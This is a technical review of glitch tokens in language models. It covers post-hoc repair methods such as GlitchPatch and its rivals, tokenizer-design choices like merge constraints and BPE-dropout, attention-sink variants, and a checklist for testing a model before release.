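GlitchPatch looks up each token number in a table of repairs after the tokenizer has encoded the text, so the tokenizer and its merge rules stay unchanged. If "rastructure" appears as a token of its own, the program replaces its number with the numbers of smaller tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" has a different number, so it stays as it is.

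The difficult part is building the table. Tang and colleagues do this once for each model, in four steps:

1. List the possible splits. Any normal token in the vocabulary may serve as a piece, even if BPE would never have used it to build this particular token. The pieces together must give exactly the same bytes.
2. Rank the splits with a quick score and keep the best eight.
3. Test these eight in full prompts. A split must pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting test. Twelve further prompts determine its utility score.
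4. Test the winner on four new prompts. If it fails any of them, the token stays unrepaired, and the program does not try the runner-up.

The quick score for a split $p$ into pieces $v_1,\dots,v_k$ is

$$J(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} f(v_j) + 0.5\sum_{j=2}^{k} f(v_{j-1},v_j) + 0.02\,\Delta$$

where $f$ is the share of three short tests that a piece or a pair of neighbouring pieces fails, and $\Delta$ is the number of added tokens. Lower scores are better.

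In an invented example, "ra", "structure", "struct" and "ure" never fail individually, but "ra" followed by "structure" fails two of the three tests. The split "ra" + "structure" then scores 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.02 = 0.353. If the pairs in "ra" + "struct" + "ure" pass all three tests, that split scores only 0.04, because it adds two tokens. Without the term for pairs, the scores would be 0.02 and 0.04, and the program would choose the split that fails.

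Without this term, the fix rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell by 5.77 points to 81.73%. Allowing only pieces from the token's own merge history lowered the fix rate by 13.68 points.

The utility score in the third step weighs repairs against new errors:

$$U = \frac{N_{fix}}{m} - \kappa\,\frac{N_{reg}}{m_+} - \lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{B}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts (12), and $m_+$ is the number that the model passed with the original token. $N_{fix}$ counts failed prompts that now pass, and $N_{reg}$ counts passed prompts that now fail. By default, $\kappa$ is 2, $\lambda$ is 0.02, and $B$, the most tokens a repair may add, is 8. The program accepts a split only if $U$ is above 0.05.

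Take a token that passed 4 of the 12 prompts at first, and two possible splits that each add two tokens. One fixes 7 prompts and breaks none:

$$U = \frac{7}{12} - 0 - 0.02\times\frac{2}{8} = 0.578$$

The other fixes all 8 failed prompts but breaks 1 that used to pass:

$$U = \frac{8}{12} - 2\times\frac{1}{4} - 0.02\times\frac{2}{8} = 0.162$$

Both splits end up passing 11 of the 12 prompts, but the one that breaks nothing scores more than three times as high. The added tokens hardly affect the result.

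Dividing by $m_+$ has the odd side effect of making the penalty harshest for the worst tokens. If the original token passed only two prompts, breaking one of them subtracts a full point, and no number of repairs can make up for it. The program would reject a split that raised the token from 2 passes to 11 if it broke one of the original two. If the original token passed no prompts, the formula would divide by zero, so the program leaves the token alone. This happens with only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens.

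Tang and colleagues also compared their search with fixed rules for splitting the same glitch tokens. Undoing each token's last merge fixed 38% to 44% of the tokens in three models. Splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54%, even with no limit on length. The full search fixed 85% to 89%.

Puzzlingly, the fix rate on Qwen3.8-27B was higher when the program relied on the ranking alone and skipped the full tests (85.34%) than when it kept only the top-ranked split and then tested it (71.83%). If both versions started from the same top-ranked split, the program must have rejected many working replacements during testing.

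About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no usable split, mostly because they are already single bytes or very short units. For another 5.6%, no split had a high enough utility score.

### Comparing the four repairs

Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on the ten models they had tested with GlitchQuiz. The models' vocabularies contain about 1.58 million normal tokens in total.

| Method | Mean fix rate | Normal tokens broken | Average build time | Slowdown |
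|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

The slowdown for GlitchPatch assumes that one request in ten contains a repaired token. On those requests alone, it is between 0.33% and 0.71%.

GlitchPatch outperforms the other methods on almost every measure, but the comparison comes from a preprint by its developers. Five of the preprint's six authors also worked on GlitchEdit, so they were comparing two of their own methods with two from other groups. They plan to release the code and data on publication.

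The other groups' methods did much worse here than in their own papers. GlitchProber's average fell from 50.06% to 24.63%, although the models differ. GlitchCleaner allows a closer comparison because both papers tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. Fan and colleagues report a fix rate of 95.09%, while Tang and colleagues report 68.07%. The spelling and length tasks don't explain the gap, since GlitchCleaner averaged only 68.3% even for the tokens that failed repetition. Fan and colleagues trained and tested with the same prompt, which probably inflated their figure. Tang and colleagues may also have set up the adapter less well than its inventors would. An independent group would have to run both to find out.

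Some of the preprint's other numbers are hard to reconcile. In samples of 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models, GlitchPatch had rules for at most 89.9% of the tokens in any model. It can't fix a token without a rule, yet it supposedly fixed 91.04% of all glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 70B, one of the five. Sampling error might explain part of this gap. The preprint also reports that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 solved 77.5% of a sample from GSM8K, while Fan and colleagues measured 34.6% for v0.1 and 50.1% for v0.3. Different prompts can change such scores, but this difference is large.

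The regression rate of zero follows from the design. Normal tokens aren't in the table, so the model receives the same input as before and gives the same answer. The other methods broke fewer than 0.05% of normal tokens on average, so this advantage is small.

It is more useful to ask whether a replacement disturbs the text around it, since its first and last pieces get new neighbours and the search can't test them all. For each of three models, Tang and colleagues wrote 500 sentences containing a repaired token and asked questions that depended only on the normal words. Six answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. On four standard benchmarks, 489 of the roughly 31,600 questions contained a token with a rule. Five of those answers improved and two got worse. Any harm to ordinary text therefore seems slight.

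The benefits are also smaller in realistic tasks than on the quiz. Tang and colleagues also used entity questions, copying and code completion to check the quiz. On these tasks, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, while GlitchCleaner reached 57.9%. Tokens without a rule account for less than half of the shortfall. If 85% of the tokens had rules and the rest stayed at 45.2%, those with rules would still have scored only about 72%. Passing three short tests evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can use the token. The tasks may also be difficult with normal tokens.

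Tang and colleagues' most convincing result is that the repair reduced prediction error by an average of 3.8% over the 32 tokens that follow a glitch token. Those tokens are the same with and without the repair, so the gain can't come from easier spelling or from counting different tokens. The models must be getting more useful information from the smaller pieces.

Tang and colleagues also report that all four repairs made unsafe answers less common.

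### Choosing a repair

The choice of method depends first on what the developer can change. Someone who can only send text to a hosted model can't use any of the four methods. They can sometimes avoid the bad token by rewriting the string, such as by writing "fort awesome" instead of "fortawesome", but this changes the text.

A company that runs a fixed model and controls the token numbers should probably try GlitchPatch first. It is quick to build and easy to undo, and it doesn't require access to weights or activations. If only a dozen strings cause trouble in a product, the developer could choose the splits by hand and test them. The repair works on the prompt, though, so if the model generates a glitch token, it presumably receives the unrepaired token as input at the next step unless the software also patches the generated text.

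Tokens that have no good split need a repair inside the model. GlitchEdit is simpler when input and output embeddings are separate, since it adds no computation when the model runs. GlitchCleaner could handle the other cases, preferably with training prompts that resemble real use and a short list of tokens, so that the gate stays closed most of the time. GlitchProber now seems more useful for studying failures than for repairing a product.

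A short list is also preferable for GlitchPatch because the broad tests flag some very common tokens. Replacing those would lengthen many prompts and change how the model processes a lot of ordinary text. A developer can limit the list to tokens that cause errors in the product's own tasks.

None of these methods was designed for faults that involve several normal tokens. A table of single token numbers can't be used to detect an improbable bigram, although a developer could add an entry for the pair and split its text between characters instead. Long repetitions need something like the sink-neuron patch. If overlapping features cause the failure, there may be no faulty token to replace.

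### What to retest after an update

A repair applies only to the model it was built for. Even light fine-tuning can change which tokens fail and which pieces work. GlitchProber's averages and GlitchCleaner's adapter also depend on the old activations, and a new version that starts from the unedited weights lacks GlitchEdit's changes.

An outdated table can do harm. Suppose that the new model has learned "rastructure" properly. The old rule would still replace it, perhaps with pieces that the new model handles worse. The guarantee for normal tokens would no longer hold, because a normal token would now be in the table. After each update, the developer should therefore:

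1. Check that every entry in the table still has the same token number and that its replacement gives the same bytes.
2. Test the vocabulary with the repair switched off, remove rules for tokens that now work, and look for new failures.
3. Rebuild the remaining rules, which took Tang and colleagues between 22 minutes and about two hours per model.
4. Test the repaired tokens with prompts that played no part in building the rules, and check normal words next to them.
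5. Run the product's own tasks with and without the repair, with separate results for each language and for code.

If the tokenizer changes, the developer also has to repeat the search for bad pairs.

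## Preventing bad sequences when a tokenizer and model are built

Every glitch token is in the vocabulary before training starts, when a developer can remove it safely because no model depends on it yet. Later choices, such as how to split the training text and which kind of attention to use, affect the other failures.

### Matching the tokenizer's data to the model's

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were both trained on the Pile, but GPT-J used GPT-2's vocabulary, while GPT-NeoX used one built from the Pile. Land and Bartolo confirmed failures for 200 of 999 suspect tokens in GPT-J and only 10 of 993 in GPT-NeoX. As in the comparison with OLMo, where the training text differed and the vocabulary was almost the same, the model whose vocabulary was not built from its training text had far more failures.

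Other differences between GPT-NeoX and GPT-J confound this comparison. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters and GPT-J has 6 billion, and larger models often fail on fewer tokens. The two teams also used different training settings. Size is probably not the main reason, because Pythia has only 6.7 billion parameters, uses the Pile vocabulary and failed on 14 tokens. A controlled test would train the same model twice, changing only the text used to build the tokenizer, and count the failures.

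In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained 1.27-billion-parameter models that differed only in their tokenizers. The training text contained English, 30 other languages, mathematics and code. The model whose tokenizer was built from a similar mixture needed 0.713 bits to predict each byte of new text, compared with 0.738 for the model whose tokenizer was built from English alone. The gap is about 23 times the standard deviation between training runs with different random seeds. Bits per byte is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show how many glitch tokens each model has.

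A developer may also have good reasons not to match the data exactly. In Meister's experiments, one version of BPE made token counts for the same content much more equal across languages, but raised error from 0.713 to 0.726 bits per byte. Meister suggests, but did not test, that error rose because the vocabulary gained tokens for languages that were rare in the training text, and the embeddings of those tokens received few updates. If so, a fairer vocabulary needs more training text in those languages, or it will contain more under-trained tokens.

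The tokenizer's training text and the model's training text also have to go through the same cleaning steps. In Mistral's models, most of the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found were runs of punctuation ending in a carriage return. In Yi 9B, they found "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", perhaps because a program had turned the newline code "\n" into a plain "n" in the tokenizer's data.

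Meister ran into a related fault in three tokenizers built from English text. They lacked 32 of the 256 possible byte values because the training program included only bytes that occurred in its sample, and they silently deleted the missing bytes from any text they encoded. None had an entry containing an opening brace, which is a serious problem for code. The fault also made the models look better, because their scores left out the deleted bytes. One model reached 0.371 bits per byte on code, compared with 0.399 after Meister restored the missing bytes and retrained it.

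Land and Bartolo suggest, but did not test, limiting how much each document can add to a pair's count, to stop a single document from creating vocabulary entries. With a limit of ten, the file of repeated "Lorem ipsum" words in StarCoder2's data would have added at most ten to any pair's count.

Before training, the developer can encode the model's training text and count how often each vocabulary entry occurs. Nobody has established how many occurrences are enough, and the answer probably depends on the model and on how varied the contexts are. But an entry that never occurs is a mistake unless the developer has reserved it.

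### Removing leftover fragments

Matching the tokenizer's training data to the model's doesn't prevent fragments such as " TheNitrome", which BPE leaves behind when it builds longer tokens. Jang and colleagues suggest pruning incomplete tokens from the vocabulary before training the model, and a developer could prune other fragments too.

Deleting a fragment's merge rule would also stop the tokenizer from producing the longer tokens that depend on it, as happened with "rastructure" and "Infrastructure" in Qwen. A safer method keeps the rule as an intermediate step but excludes the fragment from the final output. The tokenizer still produces "Infrastructure" as one token, and if "rastructure" is left over at the end, it splits the fragment into smaller pieces.

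GlitchPatch makes the same kind of replacement in a finished model. The advantage of making it before training is that the model learns the pieces from the split text. The rare texts that contain the fragment take slightly more tokens, but the developer can give the fragment's place in the vocabulary to a more common string. Jang and colleagues did not measure the effect of pruning.

Pruning can't remove every incomplete token because the tokenizer needs single bytes to encode rare characters. The model can therefore still write invalid text, as Firestone and colleagues proved.

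### Keeping merges within characters

Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, prevent most incomplete tokens from forming at all. Their version of BPE allows a merge only in two cases:

- Both units consist entirely of complete characters.
- The merge adds the next byte or bytes of a single character, working from left to right.

In the Japanese word サービス ("service"), ordinary BPE can join サー to E3 83, the first two bytes of ビ. Under the new rule, it must assemble all three bytes of ビ (E3 83 93) before joining ビ to サー. The improbable bigram "サーミ能" can't occur, because neither of its tokens would exist.

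Land and Arnett built tokenizers with 64,000 entries for each of 12 languages, with and without the constraint. The table gives averages over the languages. The tokenizers in the first two rows use different rules for cutting text into chunks before BPE starts, taken from OpenAI's tokenizers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Tokenizer | Mixed tokens before | Mixed tokens after | Tokens per character before | Tokens per character after |
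|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, GPT-4 rules | 1,678 | 209 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| Bytes, GPT-4o rules | 5,193 | 183 | 0.282 | 0.280 |
| SCRIPT, own rules | 6,048 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.289 |
| SCRIPT, GPT-4o rules | 8,062 | 0 | 0.284 | 0.280 |

A mixed token contains at least one complete character and part of another. The average of 5,193 mixed tokens is high because of Thai, where 42,831 of the 64,000 entries were mixed. Without Thai, the average would be about 1,770. Thai letters begin with the same two bytes, so a few early merges across character boundaries led to thousands more.

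The roughly 200 tokens that remain in the byte versions are puzzling, since the constraint should rule out mixed tokens. They may be parts of single characters, which the constraint allows. A byte vocabulary starts with 128 such parts.

On average, the constraint makes token sequences 0.3% to 1.4% shorter, probably because useful strings replace the mixed tokens in the vocabulary. Building a multilingual byte tokenizer on 16 processors took 1.3 hours with the constraint and 1.2 hours without it.

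The last two rows of the table show results for SCRIPT, an encoding that Land and Arnett designed to replace UTF-8 bytes. Each character starts as two units, one for its block (such as Cyrillic letters) and one for its place in the block. With the GPT-4o rules, text is almost the same length as with bytes. With SCRIPT's own simpler rules, Chinese text becomes about 4% longer and Thai about 6% longer. Rare characters remain split in two, and the second unit is ambiguous without the first, so some tokens still depend on their neighbours.

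Land and Arnett did not train any language models, but Meister trained a few with SCRIPT. On the general test text, SCRIPT and an otherwise similar byte tokenizer gave practically the same error (0.7134 and 0.7133 bits per byte). On a set of 215 languages, most of which were not in the training data, SCRIPT was slightly worse (2.657 and 2.638). Meister attributes the less consistent results on such languages to block units that rarely or never appeared in training.

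These experiments measured general performance and did not test improbable bigrams. The constraint prevents the pairs that Jang and colleagues tested, but some models had trouble with many of their strings even when the strings were split between characters.

### What TokEval can detect

TokEval is a program that evaluates a tokenizer without training a model. It runs 16 fixed checks, including whether all byte values are present, whether encoding and then decoding text returns the original, and whether ordinary text can produce every vocabulary entry. It also measures how the tokenizer behaves on a sample of text. Two of its measurements concern incomplete tokens: the share of multi-byte characters that the tokenizer splits, and the share of tokens that cross a character boundary and leave a character unfinished.

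A tokenizer that rarely splits characters in ordinary text can still have bad token pairs. In Meister's sample of 31 languages, Llama 3's tokenizer split 13.7% of multi-byte characters, while Mistral-Nemo's split only 0.8%. Yet in Jang and colleagues' tests, improbable bigrams failed more often in Mistral-Nemo than in Llama 3.1, which has the same vocabulary as Llama 3. Meister's measurement weights each token by how often it occurs, so improbable bigrams barely affect it because they hardly ever occur in ordinary text. A developer should therefore also list the incomplete tokens in the vocabulary.

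TokEval's scores are also too imprecise to choose between good tokenizers. When Meister used them to predict the error of models with 40 tokenizers, Llama 3's tokenizer ranked first in the predictions but 21st in the actual results. The program is best used to reject clearly faulty tokenizers before training.

### Training on varied splits

For most models, the tokenizer splits each string in only one way, so the model gets little training on other splits. BPE-dropout varies the splits by randomly skipping some merges each time the tokenizer encodes a text.

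Suppose that dropout makes the tokenizer skip each merge with a probability of 10%. When the tokenizer encodes " TheNitromeFan", it reaches " TheNitrome" and "Fan" with one merge left. It skips this merge one time in ten, and the model then receives two tokens. If the name appears 1,000 times in the training text and the tokenizer reaches this point every time, the model receives " TheNitrome" as a separate token about 100 times. Without dropout, it would never receive that token from this name.

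BPE-dropout does nothing for a string that is missing from the training text. If " TheNitromeFan" appeared only five times, the fragment would probably not appear. The method therefore helps with leftover fragments but not with a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that a small Llama model handled unusual splits of text into tokens better after fine-tuning with BPE-dropout than after fine-tuning on normally tokenized text. Methods that choose more evenly among the possible splits did as well or better.

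The effect of training on varied splits depends on how unusual the splits are. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) compared BPE-dropout with a method that trains one model on several vocabulary sizes. At the normal vocabulary size, BPE-dropout was 1.40% worse than ordinary training, and the other method was 3.44% worse. With only 2,048 entries, which break most text into small pieces, the order reversed. The ordinary model needed 2.37 bits per byte, the BPE-dropout model 1.93, and the model trained on several sizes 1.46.

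The method that needs less compute seems the better choice for repairs like GlitchPatch, which split only a few tokens in a prompt. It should help the model process the replacement pieces, although none of these results concern glitch tokens.

*StochasTok* (2025) lists several drawbacks of BPE-dropout, including heavier computation and a dependence on text length. It is also unclear how well BPE-dropout works from the start of training. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) notes that earlier work typically introduced varied splits only during fine-tuning. Land and Bartolo wrote in 2024 that direct comparisons on leading models were lacking.

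Land and Bartolo raise a similar question about weight decay. If it shrinks the embedding of a rare token whenever the token is absent, the token may be harder to learn from its few appearances. Exempting embeddings from weight decay might help, but they knew of no systematic tests of this in recent models.

### Reading bytes directly

A byte-level model receives each byte as a separate input and has no learned vocabulary. It uses no merge rules, so it cannot have leftover fragments or tokens that mix parts of different characters. The developer can also easily check whether the training text contains every input value, since there are at most 256.

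Bytes F5 to FF would still be untrained, non-ASCII characters would still consist of several bytes, and the model could still write invalid text. A rare name should be easier to spell because each of its bytes is common, but the name itself would still be rare, and learning what it refers to would still depend on the training text.

Repetition would work differently in a byte-level model. In a model with tokens, "cat cat cat" can be one token repeated, but in a byte-level model it is a cycle of four different bytes. The first attention layer then averages several vectors, so the proof that the last copy of a repeated token comes to resemble a lone token doesn't apply directly, though it still applies to a long run of a single letter. Using bytes also doesn't prevent interference between overlapping features.

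The main drawback of using bytes instead of tokens is longer sequences. In the multilingual data that Land and Arnett used, English text is about 4.7 times as long in bytes as in tokens, and Thai text is about 8.5 times as long. Attention compares every position with all earlier ones, so the Thai text would need about 70 times as many comparisons. Some newer designs group bytes into patches to reduce this computation.

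Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, argue that byte-level models only move the design problem into the model, which must learn which bytes belong together. This seems right, and it makes the constraint on merges the more practical choice for a developer mainly concerned with incomplete tokens.

### Attention that doesn't need a sink

None of the tokenizer changes stops a model from straying from its task after thousands of repetitions of a common word, because that failure depends on how attention works.

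One option is to add a learned sink term $b$ to the softmax. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a design of this kind. If $s_{i,j}$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the weight becomes

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

The attention weights can now add up to less than 1, so a head can output almost nothing without a sink token. Gated attention has a similar effect. It multiplies the head's output by a gate, a set of values between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector.

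Switches of this kind nearly eliminated attention sinks in Sun and colleagues' 2026 experiments. Massive activations can occur without sinks, so a developer should measure both. The experiments did not include long repetitions, so they do not show whether either design keeps a model on its task during one.

In theory, the two designs would behave differently. Suppose every copy of a word has a score of 0 and $b$ is 2, so the sink term counts as much as about 7.4 copies. In the first layer, a lone word gets $1/(1+7.4)$, or 12%, of the weight, while a thousand copies together get over 99%. The attention output at the last copy is about eight times as large as for the lone word, so the two no longer look alike. Yona and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to this design because it relies on weights that add up to 1.

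The proof should still work with gated attention. The last copy of a repeated word starts with the same vector as the word alone, so both get the same gate in the first layer, and their outputs become more similar as the number of copies grows. The gate might prevent a false sink, but the model could still reach the state it would have for a single word.

In both designs, the copies also reduce the instruction's share of attention. A model with a learned sink term might therefore stop following the instruction without processing the last copy as if it were the start of a text. Running the same repetition test on two small models, one with each design, would show whether these predictions hold.

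### A release check

Land and Bartolo recommend looking for under-trained tokens after a small training run, when mistakes in text cleaning are still easy to fix. A small run is less reliable for choosing between similar tokenizers. When Meister increased the models from 596 million to 1.27 billion parameters, about one in eight pairs of tokenizers swapped rank.

The finished model then needs a test for each cause of failure:

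| Cause | Test set | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Under-trained tokens | All entries with few occurrences in the training text, plus the most suspicious 2% by embedding | The same strings split into smaller tokens, and common tokens of similar length in the same script |
| Dependent pairs | All possible pairs of incomplete tokens | The same text split between characters |
| Long repetitions | 100 common words, each repeated from ten times up to the context limit after an instruction | The same instruction followed by equally many varied words |
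| Overlapping features | Prompts that mix topics from the product's different uses | The same prompts with one topic left out |

The first two test sets can cover every candidate, and the third can cover a wide range. The last is only a sample of an enormous number of combinations, so passing it is much weaker evidence.

Jang and colleagues' four prompts, along with some tasks from the product itself, are a good starting point for testing single tokens and pairs. Their test counts a token or pair as faulty only if all four answers are wrong. This rule is sensible for proving that a fault exists but too lenient for a release, because even one wrong answer affects the user. The release check should therefore score each prompt separately.

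The developer should set the pass criterion before running the tests. A reasonable one has two parts:

1. In each row, the failure rate is less than one percentage point above the control's, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.
2. No string that the product is known to need, such as a customer's name or a code identifier, fails at all.

Suppose that 12 of 3,000 suspect prompts fail, compared with 9 of 3,000 controls. The difference is 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. The whole interval is below the one-point limit, so the model passes the first part. That limit is a matter of judgment. In a vocabulary with 71,000 possible pairs, it would still allow about 700 bad ones, which the developer could add to a table of repairs. A medical or financial product might need a stricter limit.

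Developers should rerun the whole check after any change to the vocabulary, merge rules, text cleaning, attention code or model weights, including light fine-tuning. After changing the system prompt or chat template, they should rerun at least the repetition and mixed-topic tests, since context alone can change how a model responds to the same input. If a user reports a failing string that the test set missed, developers should add it and similar strings to the set, then rerun that row.
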